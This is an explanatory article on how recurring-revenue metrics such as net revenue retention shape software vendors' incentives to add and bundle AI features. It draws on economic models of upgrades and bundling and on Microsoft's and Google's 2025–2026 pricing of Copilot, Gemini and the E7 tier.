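# How recurring-revenue models shape AI vendors' incentives to expand capabilities

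## What is recurring revenue, and how is its growth measured?

Recurring revenue is income that a company collects repeatedly from the same customers, usually because they subscribe. Newspapers and telephone companies have long relied on it. Most business software is now sold this way, as is most of the AI that organisations buy, whether for a subscription fee, a charge by use, or a mix of the two. Investors who value such a company look at the total its customers pay and at net revenue retention (NRR), which compares what the customers of a year ago pay today with what they paid then.

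A vendor can raise NRR by selling its existing customers additional functions, and AI features are the obvious candidate. *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026), by the consultancy Bain, describes growth in software as shifting towards AI features and agents. (SaaS, or "software as a service", is software that customers rent over the internet.) Does a vendor whose investors watch NRR have an incentive to switch on AI features for customers who did not ask for them and may not need them? If so, which contract terms weaken that incentive?

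"Capability" can mean the functions a particular customer can use. For example, a police department that only stored body-camera video last year may now have software that drafts officers' reports from it. The word can also mean the power of the underlying model, or what the AI can do for anyone who has it. Either can grow without the other, since a vendor can turn on a two-year-old model for a thousand new customers and a laboratory can train a much stronger model without releasing it. Net revenue retention (NRR) is directly related to the functions customers have. It is at best indirectly related to model power, through the money that growing subscriptions bring in and the demand they create for better models, and that link needs separate evidence.

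### Buying a copy, renting access

Software companies used to sell mostly perpetual licences. The buyer paid once, ran the program on its own machines and could keep that version for as long as it liked. When the vendor improved the program, it had to persuade each buyer to pay for the upgrade, and the buyer's technicians then had to install it. A buyer that kept the old version paid the vendor nothing more, apart from any support fee.

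A subscriber pays by the month or year and loses the right to use the software when the payments stop. The program usually runs on the vendor's servers, and people reach it through a web browser. Customers generally share one copy, though some large customers get a separate installation and some vendors rent out software that customers install themselves. When the vendor changes the shared copy, the product changes for everyone using it at once. Customers don't have to install anything, and often they don't have to agree to the change.

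In a small and harmless example, Fastly (2026), a company whose network speeds up and protects other firms' websites, reported in its results for the end of 2025 that it had extended custom dashboards and alerts to all customers by default, with no need to buy its monitoring package. Vendors can deliver paid functions the same way. The code is typically on the servers already, and after a sale the vendor changes a setting on the customer's account to give access. A customer that does nothing keeps the old product under a licence, but under a hosted subscription the vendor can arrange for that customer to get the new one.

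### What vendors count

The basic measure of recurring revenue is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. If a firm pays $50 a month for each of 200 seats (named users), or $10,000 a month, it adds $120,000 to the vendor's ARR on the day its subscription starts, when the vendor may have collected one month's fee or nothing. Because ARR measures commitments on a single date, it can be much higher than the revenue in a company's accounts.

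Expansion revenue is extra revenue from existing customers. It can come from more users, more use, higher prices or added products. If the firm above hires 20 people who need the software, its yearly bill rises by $12,000. The firm might also add a module, which is a separately priced function such as automatic meeting summaries. At $10 a seat each month, the original 200 seats would bring in another $24,000 a year. The vendor may instead sell packages in tiers, with more functions at each higher price. Moving the 200 seats from the $50 tier to an $80 tier that includes the summaries adds $72,000 a year.

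Growth in seats mostly follows the customer's own hiring. SBI's *The Great Unbundling*, a consultancy's study of software pricing, describes the old pattern, in which a customer hired more developers, each needed a seat, and net revenue retention (NRR) rose predictably. Growth from modules and higher tiers depends on the vendor having something new to sell. Many companies grow in both ways. Axon (2026), which sells Tasers, body cameras and evidence software to police, attributed most of its 2025 growth in software and services revenue to more users and to existing customers buying premium add-ons.

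AI model companies often publish "run-rate revenue", which is different from ARR. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) explains that they typically calculate it by multiplying the most recent month's revenue by twelve. The result is often taken for ARR, but customers may not have committed to a full year. If metered use was unusually high that month, the extra revenue is also multiplied by twelve.

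### Gross and net retention

Two percentages measure how recurring revenue from a fixed group of customers changes over a year. Both exclude customers who signed up after the year began.

GRR = (starting revenue − reductions − departures) ÷ starting revenue

NRR = (starting revenue + expansion − reductions − departures) ÷ starting revenue

Gross revenue retention (GRR) counts reductions and departures but not upgrades, so it cannot exceed 100%. Reductions are revenue lost when customers cut seats, drop modules or move to a cheaper tier, and departures are revenue lost when customers leave altogether.

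Suppose a group of customers pays a vendor $10.0m a year, and over the following twelve months this happens:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Starting revenue | 10.0 |
| Departures | −0.6 |
| Reductions | −0.3 |
| Added modules | +2.0 |
| Revenue from the same group a year later | 11.1 |

GRR is 9.1 ÷ 10.0, or 91%. NRR is 11.1 ÷ 10.0, or 111%. Without the modules, the group's payments shrink by 9% a year, and at that pace they would halve in a little over seven years. This level of retention is typical, since Bain puts average gross retention in software at around 90% or better. Even a vendor with typical retention must therefore find about $0.9m of new revenue in this group each year to keep the total from falling. Better service could at most remove the losses and bring NRR to 100%, so anything above that has to come from expansion.

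Retention rates are comparable only when they cover the same period. A guide from the payments company Stripe, *Net revenue retention vs gross revenue retention*, describes a business that starts a month with $100,000 of recurring revenue and ends it with $97,000, including $2,000 of new sales to existing customers. Its GRR, which excludes those sales, is 95%. That is higher than the 91% above, but it is a monthly rate, and a business that kept 95% every month would have about 54% of its original revenue after a year.

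Investors care about differences of a few points in NRR because growth compounds. At an NRR of 126%, $10.0m becomes $12.6m after one year, $15.9m after two and $20.0m after three. At 107%, the same doubling takes about ten years. Both rates are realistic, as Axon reported 125% for the end of 2025 and SBI's average for software companies in early 2025 was 107.1%. To hold 126%, the vendor needs $2.6m of net growth from the same customers in the first year and $4.1m in the third, when they have already bought what it was selling in the first.

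### What NRR leaves out

Generally accepted accounting principles, the rules for American company accounts, do not define NRR. Each company writes its own definition, and the definitions differ in ways that substantially change the result.

In its February 2026 letter to shareholders, Axon divides one month's subscription, warranty and support revenue from a base group of police and other agencies by the same group's revenue in that month a year earlier. The metric "includes customers, if any, that terminated during the annual period", so cancellations lower it. Axon also lowers the figure by including the whole contract in the starting revenue, even if the customer is still rolling it out. If a department has signed up 1,000 officers but equipped only 400 when the year begins, equipping the other 600 does not count as growth. The calculation "purposely excludes the lower-margin hardware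 subscription component of the customer contracts", though a police department pays for that part too.

Five years earlier, Fastly's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to the US securities regulator, defined the company's dollar-based net expansion rate differently. Fastly took revenue only from "customers who remained customers as of the last day of the given period" and divided it by the revenue from those same customers a year before, so customers who had left were excluded from both figures. In the worked example above, this also removes the lost $0.6m from the starting revenue, which raises the rate from 111% to 118% (11.1 ÷ 9.4) without any customer paying more.

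Fastly, to its credit, published three versions side by side for the last quarter of 2020:

| Fastly's measure | What it compares | Customers who left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar-based net expansion rate | A period with the same period a year earlier | Left out | 143% |
| Net retention rate | The last month with the same month a year earlier | Counted | 115% |
| 12-month net retention rate | The last twelve months with the twelve before | Counted | 137% |

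Spending doubles in about two years at 143% a year, and in five at 115%. In the body of the letter, Fastly's management cited the 143% as a sign of its ability to win more business from existing customers. Departures probably explain little of the gap, because Fastly also reported keeping 99% of its annual revenue after accounting for customers who left. That figure is flattering too, since it counts only the revenue lost in the rest of the calendar year, and a customer who left in November barely affects it. The time window seems to explain more of the gap. Fastly charges by use, so a single month reflects a recent fall in traffic that a twelve-month total smooths over.

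Averaging has a similar effect. KeyBank, an American bank, has collected retention definitions from company filings. One, from a 2017 prospectus, averages the latest quarter's rate with those of the three quarters before. If a vendor's quarterly rates were 120%, 117%, 113% and 106%, it would report 114% and look healthy despite the decline. Ordway (2024), a seller of billing software, studied how public software companies calculate the measure and found far more versions of it in use than of any other common yardstick for subscription software. According to Ordway's *How SaaS Companies Calculate Net Revenue Retention*, some companies start from ARR and others from the revenue in their accounts, and they differ over which periods to compare. KeyBank counted 110 different approaches in a tally published in 2019.

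Price increases are a bigger problem for anyone using NRR to learn whether vendors are adding functions. Another of Stripe's guides, *Net revenue retention (NRR)*, lists them alongside upgrades among the things that raise the figure. The same list includes new customers, which contradicts the usual definition and would turn NRR into plain growth. In the earlier example, the group pays $9.1m after its losses. A vendor that builds nothing and raises every price by 22% ends the year at $11.1m if nobody leaves over the increase, which gives it the same 111% as the vendor that sold $2.0m of modules. So a high NRR alone doesn't establish that customers received more capability. Nor does a falling NRR establish that the vendor stopped adding features, since it may have started giving them away, as Fastly did with its dashboards.

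NRR also excludes costs. Selling existing customers $2 million of modules that cost almost nothing to run raises NRR as much as selling them $2 million of AI features with high computing costs.

Regulators have asked companies to explain their metrics but have not standardised the definitions. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, which covers the performance measures that companies choose for themselves. According to the law firm Mintz (2020), the SEC expects a company to define each measure clearly and explain how it is calculated, why investors should find it useful and how management uses it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the differences, if they are material. These disclosures help readers follow one company over several years, but they are much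 less useful for comparing companies by net revenue retention, because each company can comply while measuring something different.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, has considered going further. Its *Financial Key Performance Indicators for Business Entities* (2024), a request for public comment, links the poor comparability of company-made measures to the lack of standard definitions. FASB staff included measures that companies derive from their accounting records, which would seem to cover an NRR built on reported revenue. They excluded churn (the rate at which customers leave) and subscriber counts as non-financial. An NRR built on contract values falls somewhere between these two categories.

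FASB's *Financial KPIs for Business Entities* (2025), slides for a meeting that October, summarises 37 responses. Respondents broadly agreed that financial key performance indicators (KPIs) are not comparable from one company to another. Some did not mind, saying the measures exist to let managers describe their own business. That is a fair defence of a figure in a shareholder letter, but a weaker one when investors use the same figure to compare companies. More respondents doubted the benefit of standard definitions than expected any. The measures they most often proposed for standard definitions were EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), free cash flow and the current ratio, which tests whether a company can pay its short-term debts.

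## Why does a subscription reward adding features for existing customers?

A vendor whose existing customers pay 9% less each year, as in the worked example above, can make up the loss by finding new customers or by earning more from the ones it has. Only the extra money from existing customers raises NRR, and it is usually cheaper to earn because the vendor has already found and persuaded those customers, passed their security and legal reviews, and helped them move their data.

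A firm with 200 people who need the software has no use for a 201st seat, though, and if AI lets it do the same work with fewer people, it will buy fewer than 200. The vendor can raise the price instead, up to a limit that depends on the customer's alternatives. Let *v* be what the software is worth to the customer each year and *p* the yearly price. Let *u* be what the customer would gain each year from the best alternative, after paying for it, and *s* the cost of switching, spread over the years the customer expects to stay. The customer renews if *v* − *p* is at least *u* − *s*, so the highest price it will accept is

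*p* = *v* − *u* + *s*

Suppose the 200-seat firm that pays $120,000 a year gets $150,000 of value from the software. A rival offers an equivalent product for $110,000, so *u* is $40,000, and switching would cost the equivalent of $20,000 a year. The firm will accept a price of up to $130,000, so the vendor can charge $10,000 more without improving anything. To raise the price beyond that, it has to increase the software's value, *v*, or the switching cost, *s*. A new function worth $15,000 to the firm, which the rival doesn't offer, lifts the limit to $145,000. The function also gives the manager who uses the software something to show the finance department when the bill goes up.

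### Would a seller of licences add more?

There is a good argument that subscriptions weaken the incentive to add features. A company that sells perpetual licences competes with its own old copies, so it has to add features to earn more from existing customers. Project Syndicate's *The Operating System That Stole Christmas*, a commentary on Microsoft, bases this on the economist Ronald Coase's conjecture that a monopolist selling a durable good would have to sell it at the cost of making one more unit, which for software is about zero. On that view, Microsoft could not earn anything close to its full monopoly profit without selling upgrades.

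New features can be worth much more to a vendor that sells upgrades than to one that sells subscriptions. Suppose two vendors each normally collect $10.0m a year from existing customers, one by selling licence upgrades and the other by selling subscriptions. If they build nothing this year, the licence seller gets only support fees from those customers, while the subscription vendor keeps $9.1m at the retention rate used earlier. If the subscription vendor adds features at no extra charge, and they persuade every customer to stay without cutting their spending, it keeps $10.0m. New features are therefore worth up to $10.0m to the licence seller and at most $0.9m to the subscription vendor.

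The $0.9m is a maximum only if the vendor charges nothing for the new features. If it sells them as a module for $2.0m a year, it earns that amount every year that customers keep the module, whereas a licence seller is paid for an upgrade once. A subscription therefore makes new features less necessary for protecting existing income but more attractive as a source of additional income. Investors who watch NRR push the vendor towards additional income. The incentive seems to come from the subscription and the growth target together, since a subscription vendor whose owners didn't care about growth might well leave its product unchanged.

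### Can a vendor release too many upgrades?

In the 1990s, users of word processors complained that they had to buy new versions they didn't want just to open files other people sent them. Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *The neo-Luddite's lament*, asked why a monopolist would release such upgrades when buyers who expected them would pay less for the original product. In their model, one seller offers a program in one period and can release a better version in the next. Copies cost nothing to make, but learning each version takes effort. Users benefit from exchanging files, but the old version cannot open files made in the new one, although the new version can open old files.

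An example that fits the model shows what goes wrong. Eighty people own the program and 20 more are about to buy it. The improvement is worth 3 to everyone. Having to learn the new version is a loss of 5 to an owner, while newcomers have to learn one version or the other anyway. Being able to open the newcomers' files is worth 3 to each owner.

If the seller releases the new version, the newcomers buy it, and an owner who keeps the old one can no longer open the newcomers' files. Upgrading is worth 3 to the owner for the improvement and 3 for access to the files, minus 5 for the effort of learning the new version, so the owner will pay up to 1 for it. The seller earns 3 more from each of the 20 newcomers and 1 from each of the 80 owners, or 140 in all. But the improvement is worth only 300 to the 100 users together, less than the 400 in effort that the owners spend learning the new version.

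The original buyers foresee this and pay 3 less each for the first version, or 240 in total. Leaving aside interest, the seller ends up 100 worse off than if it had never released the upgrade. It would gain by promising not to release it, but after the first sales it does better by breaking the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Kerman and Tenev (2025) find a similar problem in products that the maker can alter after sale, such as with a software update. In their model, the maker shortens the product's life after people buy it, but would earn more if it could commit to not doing so.

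Ellison and Fudenberg find another reason for excessive upgrades when customers differ and the seller can keep its promises. Each upgrade sold makes the old version less useful to the people who still have it. The seller considers only the loss to the buyer who is just willing to pay for the old version, since that buyer sets its price. If people who value the software more also care more about exchanging files, the average user of the old version loses more than that buyer does, and the seller can sell too many upgrades. If everyone values file exchange equally, the seller bears the full loss and never sells too many upgrades for a given number of basic copies. Even then, banning the upgrade can sometimes make people better off, because the seller would sell more basic copies.

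Both results depend heavily on files being incompatible between versions. In the model with identical customers, if nobody benefits from exchanging files, every improvement is worth releasing, because an owner who dislikes the new version can keep the old one at no loss. Hosted software largely removes the file problem because everyone has the same version, but users can no longer keep the old one. When a vendor changes the shared copy, all 80 existing users have to learn the new version, whether or not it is worth the trouble to them. The model also has no competitors. Ellison and Fudenberg suggest that a real monopolist might have a further reason to add features to its upgrades, which is to avoid leaving room for a new rival.

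### What can the vendor charge its existing customers?

*Upgrades, Trade-Ins and BuyBacks* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1997 working paper, published 1998) examines how a monopolist should price a software upgrade. Customers who own the old version can prove it to get a discount, but the seller cannot charge them more than new customers because they could pose as new customers themselves.

If the improvement is small, the seller offers owners a discount and does as well as if it knew exactly who had bought the first version. If both versions also cost almost nothing to produce, every owner upgrades. If the improvement is large, the seller would rather charge owners more than newcomers, because the people who bought early tend to value the software most, but it cannot. When the new version is costly to produce, not every owner upgrades. If buyers also put little weight on the future, some people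 who value the software less may buy the new version while some owners who value it more keep the old one.

A subscription vendor is much freer to charge existing customers more than new ones, because it knows who its customers are and can quote each one a different renewal price. An existing customer could pose as a new one to avoid the higher price, but it would have to abandon its account and the data in it.

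In *Quality, Upgrades, and (the Loss of) Market Power in a Dynamic Monopoly*, Anton and Biglaiser (2008) argue that a monopolist may not capture the full value of its upgrades. In their model, a seller releases an improvement every period, forever. All buyers are alike, production is free, and each improvement is useful only to someone who has all the earlier ones. The seller might earn the full value of each improvement or only its value for a single period. If an improvement is worth 10 a year and buyers value next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's, its full value is 100. In the seller's worst case, it sells for 10.

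The price stays low because each buyer expects the others to refuse a higher one. If everyone else refuses to pay 100 for this year's improvement, the seller will offer them this year's and next year's improvements together on good terms next year. A buyer who paid 100 this year would want that package too, even though they already had part of it. Their 100 would have bought only a year's head start, which is worth 10, so they should refuse too. This works only if there are many buyers and the improvements never stop. If there is a known last period, the seller captures all the value.

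Subscribers are badly placed to hold out in this way, because refusing the renewal price costs them the whole product.

*Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service* (Choudhary, 2007) models a single publisher deciding how much to invest in product development. The investment's value differs between subscriptions and licences with optional paid upgrades because new features reach customers differently. Under most conditions, the publisher invests more when it sells subscriptions. The software is better, the publisher earns more and society as a whole gains.

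This result supports the claim that subscriptions reward adding features, but not the suspicion that the features are useless, since the extra investment raises quality in the economic model. That model leaves out competitors, and its result holds under "most conditions", so a vendor with secure customers and fixed prices could still invest less. More product development also doesn't necessarily mean more powerful AI. A vendor that trains its own models might spend the money on a stronger one, but a vendor that pays another company for access to a model will spend it on features built around that model.

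### When does it pay to give everyone the feature?

Once a vendor has built a feature, it can sell it separately, include it for everyone or reserve it for a higher tier. *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) compares these choices for a monopolist with two products. It assumes that each customer wants at most one of each, that nobody resells, and that a customer values the pair at the sum of the two products' separate values. Any of the three choices can be the most profitable, depending on what customers are willing to pay.

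Suppose a vendor sells an office suite and has built an AI assistant for it. Customer A values the suite at 30 and the AI at 2. Customer B values them at 24 and 10. The vendor knows these values but has to offer both customers the same price list.

| How the vendor sells | Earnings if the AI costs nothing to run | Earnings if it costs 8 per user |
|---|---|---|
| Separately: suite at 24, AI at 10 | 58 | 50 |
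| One bundle at 32 | 64 | 48 |
| Two tiers: 30 without AI, 34 with it | 64 | 56 |

With separate prices, both customers buy the suite at 24 and only B buys the AI at 10, so the vendor earns 58. The suite is worth 6 more than its price to A, but the vendor can't collect that 6 without losing B. The bundle is worth 32 to A and 34 to B, so at a price of 32 both buy it and the vendor earns 64. This works because the customers' valuations of the bundle are closer together than their valuations of either product. *Commodity Bundling* (Schmalensee, 1981) likewise describes bundling as a way to make buyers less diverse so that the seller can capture more of what they would be willing to pay. In that analysis, buyers as a group apparently always end up worse off under a bundle than under separate prices. Here their combined benefit falls from 6, all of it A's, to 2, all of it B's.

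If the AI costs nothing to run, two tiers also earn 64, with A buying the plain suite at 30 and B buying the version with AI at 34. If it costs 8 per user, the tiers earn more than the bundle, because under the bundle the vendor spends 8 on an assistant that A values at 2. In this example, tiers beat the bundle at any running cost above zero, and even separate prices beat it once the cost passes 6 per user.

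Net revenue retention (NRR) doesn't reflect what the AI costs to run or how much customers value it. Suppose both customers paid 24 for the suite before the AI existed, so the vendor earned 48. Bundling the AI with the suite raises revenue to 64, an NRR of 133%, whether the AI costs 0 or 8 per customer to run. If it costs 8, the vendor is left with 48, the same as before. Customer A's bill rises by 8, from 24 to 32, but the AI is worth only 2 to A. A was always willing to pay the other 6 for the suite.

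Tiers can also be wasteful, because they can make it profitable to run a feature that costs more than any customer thinks it is worth. Suppose the AI cost 12 per user, more than its value to either customer. A vendor selling it separately would drop it, but two tiers would still earn 64 − 12, or 52, compared with 48 from the suite alone. The AI gives B a reason to buy the more expensive package, which lets the vendor charge A 30 for the plain one.

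The case for bundling gets stronger as the number of products grows, provided that copies cost almost nothing. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) considers a monopolist with hundreds or thousands of digital products. If customers' values for one product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single price is 0.50, at which half the customers buy and the seller earns 0.25 per customer. With many such products, each customer likes some and not others, so most people's average value is close to 0.50. The seller can then charge slightly less than 0.50 per product for the whole collection, sell it to nearly everyone and earn almost twice as much. *A Survey on Data Pricing* (Pei, 2020) treats very large bundles as a natural result of near-zero copying costs.

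Bakos and Brynjolfsson also worked out the running cost at which bundling stops paying. If customers' values for each product are evenly spread, the limit for a bundle of two products is 14% of the highest value any customer places on a product, and for a very large bundle it is 41%. If 99% of customers have no use for any given product and the other 1% have evenly spread values, the limit falls to 0.41%. For a feature that its keenest user values at $30 a month, the limit in a very large bundle is $12.30 if all customers' values are evenly spread, and about 12 cents if 99% have no use for it.

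AI features often have a running cost. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) write in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that firms building products on another company's model typically pay by the volume of text going in and out. Each use of the feature therefore adds to the vendor's bill. When that bill is negligible, the vendor does best to give every customer the feature and raise the price of the whole product. When it is substantial, the vendor has reason to restrict the feature to a higher tier or charge for it by use, so that customers with little interest in it don't run up costs.

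Bundling also fails for reasons other than running cost. Bakos and Brynjolfsson assume that customers can ignore products they don't want, and they note that the gains can disappear if some products, such as advertisements or pornography, have negative value to some customers. An AI assistant that reads a law firm's confidential documents might have negative value to the firm. Bundling also works less well when the values a customer places on different products rise and fall together, for instance because large firms value everything more than small ones do. The seller then does better with a different bundle for each group.

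One result from research on bundling is that a seller can earn more and reach more customers by including a mediocre product in a bundle than by selling a better one alone. An office-software company with an average AI assistant may therefore beat a smaller specialist with a good one.

### Features that make leaving harder

Lock-in, a high *s* in the renewal formula, occurs when leaving a vendor is so expensive or disruptive that a customer stays on worse terms than a new buyer would accept. Some features raise both *v* and *s*. An assistant that stores three years of meeting notes, or that staff have built into their daily routine, is harder to replace than a spelling checker, since a customer can move to another product with a spelling checker and lose nothing.

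The 200-seat firm pays $120,000 a year for software worth $150,000 to it, and a rival offers an equivalent for $110,000. Staying is worth $30,000 a year to the firm. Leaving is worth $40,000 less $20,000 in switching costs, so the firm stays by a margin of $10,000. Now the vendor sells it a meeting assistant for $15,000 a year, exactly what the assistant is worth to the firm. Staying is still worth $30,000, but the assistant's stored notes add $10,000 a year to the cost of switching. Leaving is now worth only $10,000, so the margin grows to $20,000. The vendor earns more from the firm and is less likely to lose it.

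If the rival then copies the assistant and gives it away, leaving becomes worth $15,000 more to the firm, but staying is still better by $5,000. If the assistant had stored nothing, the firm would now leave. A feature's lead lasts only until competitors match it, but its records accumulate as long as people use it. This suggests that a vendor should try hard to get such a feature into use early, even at a low price, and that giving it away at first may be a sound investment.

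Ellison and Fudenberg left renting, now the normal way to sell business software, out of their model, partly because a monopolist that rents out software could exploit users who have already gone to the trouble of setting it up. Buyers can foresee this lock-in and hold out for a lower initial price or the right to take their data with them. How far this protects them depends on whether the person signing the contract knows which features the vendor will add later.

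### What would count as evidence?

Some predictions from these models could turn out to be wrong. The bundling example implies that features which cost little to run should reach every customer quickly, while expensive ones should appear in higher tiers or carry a usage charge. As computing gets cheaper, a feature should move from the top tier to the basic one, unless usage rises enough to keep the total cost high. A vendor that includes a costly feature for everyone at the same price, year after year, is either making a mistake or counting on lock-in to recover the cost.

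Bundles should also bring price increases when vendors add AI, and those increases should fall on customers like A, who barely use it. Data on individual customers' use would test this better than revenue figures. If the customers whose bills rose most are also the heaviest users, they are probably paying for something they want.

One sign of lock-in is a low introductory price on features that store a customer's data or run its daily work, followed by larger increases at later renewals. If lock-in is at work, customers who use those features should also leave less often than similar customers who don't, even after rivals offer the same functions. However, satisfied customers may be more likely both to adopt new features and to stay, which could produce the same difference without lock-in.

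It is hard to test whether subscriptions make vendors add more features than licences would. Comparing subscription companies with licence companies won't answer the question, because companies choose how to sell. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of Enterprise Software Licensing Models*, find that a vendor should sell software for customers to install themselves when customers gain little from one another's use of it and expect little improvement in the next version. Subscription vendors may therefore add more features partly because companies with more improvements on the way are more likely to choose subscriptions. A better test would follow individual companies as they switch from licences to subscriptions, and count the features customers adopted as well as those the company released.

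## How do business software vendors turn AI features into higher subscriptions?

Microsoft has used most of the available methods of charging existing customers for AI, so its prices are useful for comparing those methods. Its main subscription, Microsoft 365, combines Office programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook with email and storage, and the more expensive packages add security tools. The E3 and E5 packages are for large organisations, the Business packages are for smaller ones, and F1 is for frontline workers such as shop staff.

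Microsoft uses the name Copilot for nearly all its AI products, which makes its price lists hard to read. Copilot Chat is an assistant that comes with the Microsoft 365 subscription. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a fuller assistant that also draws on an organisation's own documents, and customers pay extra for it. Security Copilot helps technicians investigate cyberattacks. Microsoft sold it separately until late 2025, then began adding it to E5 subscriptions.

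### A module that few customers buy

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a list price of $30 per user per month on top of a subscription. For a firm on Microsoft 365 E3, which cost $36 per user per month until July 2026, buying Copilot for everyone would have raised the bill by 83%. Most firms have not done so. In March 2026, Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that advises Microsoft's customers, put purchases at just over 3% of 450 million business subscribers. Microsoft had been offering some customers discounts on Copilot, apparently without much effect on sales.

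Three per cent of Microsoft's 450 million subscribers is 13.5 million seats, which would bring in about $4.9bn a year at the list price of $30 a month. Microsoft could collect the same amount by charging all 450 million subscribers another 90 cents a month. Both figures are too high because they ignore discounts, but the comparison explains why a small rise for everyone is tempting. A general rise also brings in money from customers who don't think the module is worth $30, as long as they don't leave.

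The module's price has also stayed at $30 while the AI behind it has changed. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the new E7 Microsoft 365 tier*, Microsoft 365 Copilot now offers the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Existing customers got a more powerful model at no extra charge, so a stronger model raises Microsoft's NRR only if it leads more people to buy the module or a higher tier. Microsoft presumably passes some of the fee to the companies whose models it uses, which is one way office subscriptions help pay for more powerful AI.

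### The same AI for everyone, at a higher price

In December 2025 Microsoft announced higher list prices for most of its business packages from 1 July 2026, and more AI, security and management features. The table gives US prices per user per month from TechInformed's *Microsoft to raise Microsoft 365 business prices by up to 33%*, Office Watch's *Microsoft Announces Global Microsoft 365 Price Increases* and Neowin's *Microsoft announces major Microsoft 365 commercial price hike effective 2026*.

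| Package | Before | From July 2026 | Rise | Extra per year for 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 F1 | $2.25 | $3.00 | 33% | $9,000 |
| Business Basic | $6.00 | $7.00 | 17% | $12,000 |
| Business Standard | $12.50 | $14.00 | 12% | $18,000 |
| Business Premium | $22.00 | $22.00 | 0% | $0 |
| Office 365 E1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | 0% | $0 |
| Office 365 E3 | $23.00 | $26.00 | 13% | $36,000 |
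| Microsoft 365 E3 | $36.00 | $39.00 | 8% | $36,000 |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $57.00 | $60.00 | 5% | $36,000 |

Sources disagree about how much of Microsoft's Office price increase is a charge for AI. *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026* (Foley, 2025) reports that company officials attributed the increase to AI features such as Copilot Chat and to the security and management tools Microsoft was adding. *Microsoft 365 for business is getting a price hike for enterprises* (Windows Latest, 2026) states without qualification that the whole increase is for AI.

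The table makes that unlikely. Microsoft says it has given Copilot Chat to all Microsoft 365 users, but those on Business Premium pay no more than before. The two E3 packages gained protection against fraudulent email. Microsoft 365 E3 and E5 gained tools, previously sold as add-ons, for managing employees' devices. Some of the increase is probably a charge for those tools, and some may be an ordinary price rise.

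Nobody outside Microsoft can separate these parts. In its customer FAQ, Microsoft (2026) attributes the price increase to the value of the whole suite rather than to individual features. A customer that renews Microsoft 365 E3 at list price for the same number of users has an NRR of 108%, whether its staff use Copilot Chat daily or have never opened it.

Google's office suite, Workspace, is a clearer example. Until January 2025, its Business Standard plan cost $12 per user per month, and customers could add Google's Gemini assistant for another $20. Google then included Gemini in the plan and raised the price to $14. Customers who had been buying both saved $18 per user per month, while those who had wanted only the office programs paid $2 more.

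Google's revenue from Business Standard customers would rise if fewer than one seat in ten had the Gemini add-on. If 5 of 100 seats had it, Google would lose $18 on each of those seats, or $90, and gain $2 on each of the other 95, or $190. At 10 seats, the loss and the gain would be equal. The less popular an add-on is, the more its vendor gains by including it for everyone at a slightly higher price, at least before counting the cost of running the AI.

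By the same arithmetic, Microsoft could give every business subscriber the full $30 assistant for an extra 90 cents a month and lose no revenue. Instead, it gives everyone Copilot Chat, with what it calls standard access to the AI tools inside Word and Excel, and sells the fuller assistant as a separate module. The bundling models in the previous section predict this if the fuller assistant costs a lot to run. Microsoft may also still expect to sell many more seats at $30, and its prices fit either explanation.

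Some vendors include AI without raising the price. In September 2023, Zoom released its AI Companion to paying accounts at no extra charge. Microsoft has done the same for Business Premium, at least for now. A vendor may do this to keep customers, to win new ones from rivals, or to sell something more expensive later to customers used to the free version. Only the last can raise NRR above 100%, so including a feature for free is weak evidence that growth targets are behind it, unless a charge follows.

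### Release first, charge at renewal

Microsoft raised prices for most of its business customers after adding AI features to their subscriptions. It began putting Copilot Chat into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote in September 2025. At its Ignite conference in November, it announced more AI features for existing subscriptions, and Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Commercial is Getting More Expensive in 2026* points out that customers did not need to buy the $30 module to get them. Microsoft announced the price increase in early December, and it took effect the following July.

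Customers choose whether to buy a separate module, but when a vendor turns a feature on by default and includes its cost in the renewal price, they pay for it unless they act, usually by changing package or leaving. By the time the bill arrives, their staff may have used the feature for months, which makes it harder to give up. That period is also a free trial, so a firm that found the feature useless can use that knowledge when it negotiates the renewal.

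How soon a customer pays more for new features depends on its contract. Microsoft gives all existing customers the new features by default but keeps them on their current price until they renew. A firm that signed a three-year agreement in June 2026 will have the additions at the old price until June 2029, while a firm whose agreement ended that August paid the new price almost from the start.

The price rise also reaches Microsoft's revenue slowly, because customers start paying it only when they renew. If all E3 customers had three-year agreements with evenly spread end dates, only a third would renew in the first year, and by the end of that year the 8.3% increase would have raised what the group was paying by about 2.8%. An investor who saw NRR rise in 2028 might credit new features, when part of the cause was a price increase Microsoft announced in 2025.

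Security Copilot reached E5 customers in a similar way, but with a limit on use. Microsoft started in November 2025 with E5 customers that were already paying for Security Copilot, then extended it to the rest, giving each 30 days' notice before activation. A customer gets 400 "security compute units" a month for every 1,000 users, up to 10,000 units. A firm with 25,000 users reaches the maximum, so one with 50,000 gets half as much per person. Copilot Chat has no such published allowance in the July package. One would expect a limit on a feature like Security Copilot, which costs the vendor money each time a customer uses it.

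### A new tier at the top

In May 2026 Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 E7 at $99 per user per month. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 E7*, it was the company's first new enterprise tier since E5 in 2015. It includes everything in E5, the $30 Copilot module, the Entra Suite tools for controlling who can access which systems, and Agent 365. Agent 365 lets a company monitor and restrict AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

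*Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available* (carolinestanford, Microsoft, 2026) lists a separate price of $15 for Agent 365. Microsoft therefore sells companies agents and then a tool for tracking agents, including those from other vendors. Companies need such tools, but they also give Microsoft something to sell to a customer whose first AI purchase caused a problem.

Microsoft argues that E7 costs less than buying its parts separately. At July 2026 prices, E7 costs $99, while E5, Copilot and Agent 365 together cost $105 before counting Entra Suite, so the claim is true for a customer that wants all of them. A customer that wants only E5 and Copilot would pay $9 more for E7 than the $90 those two cost.

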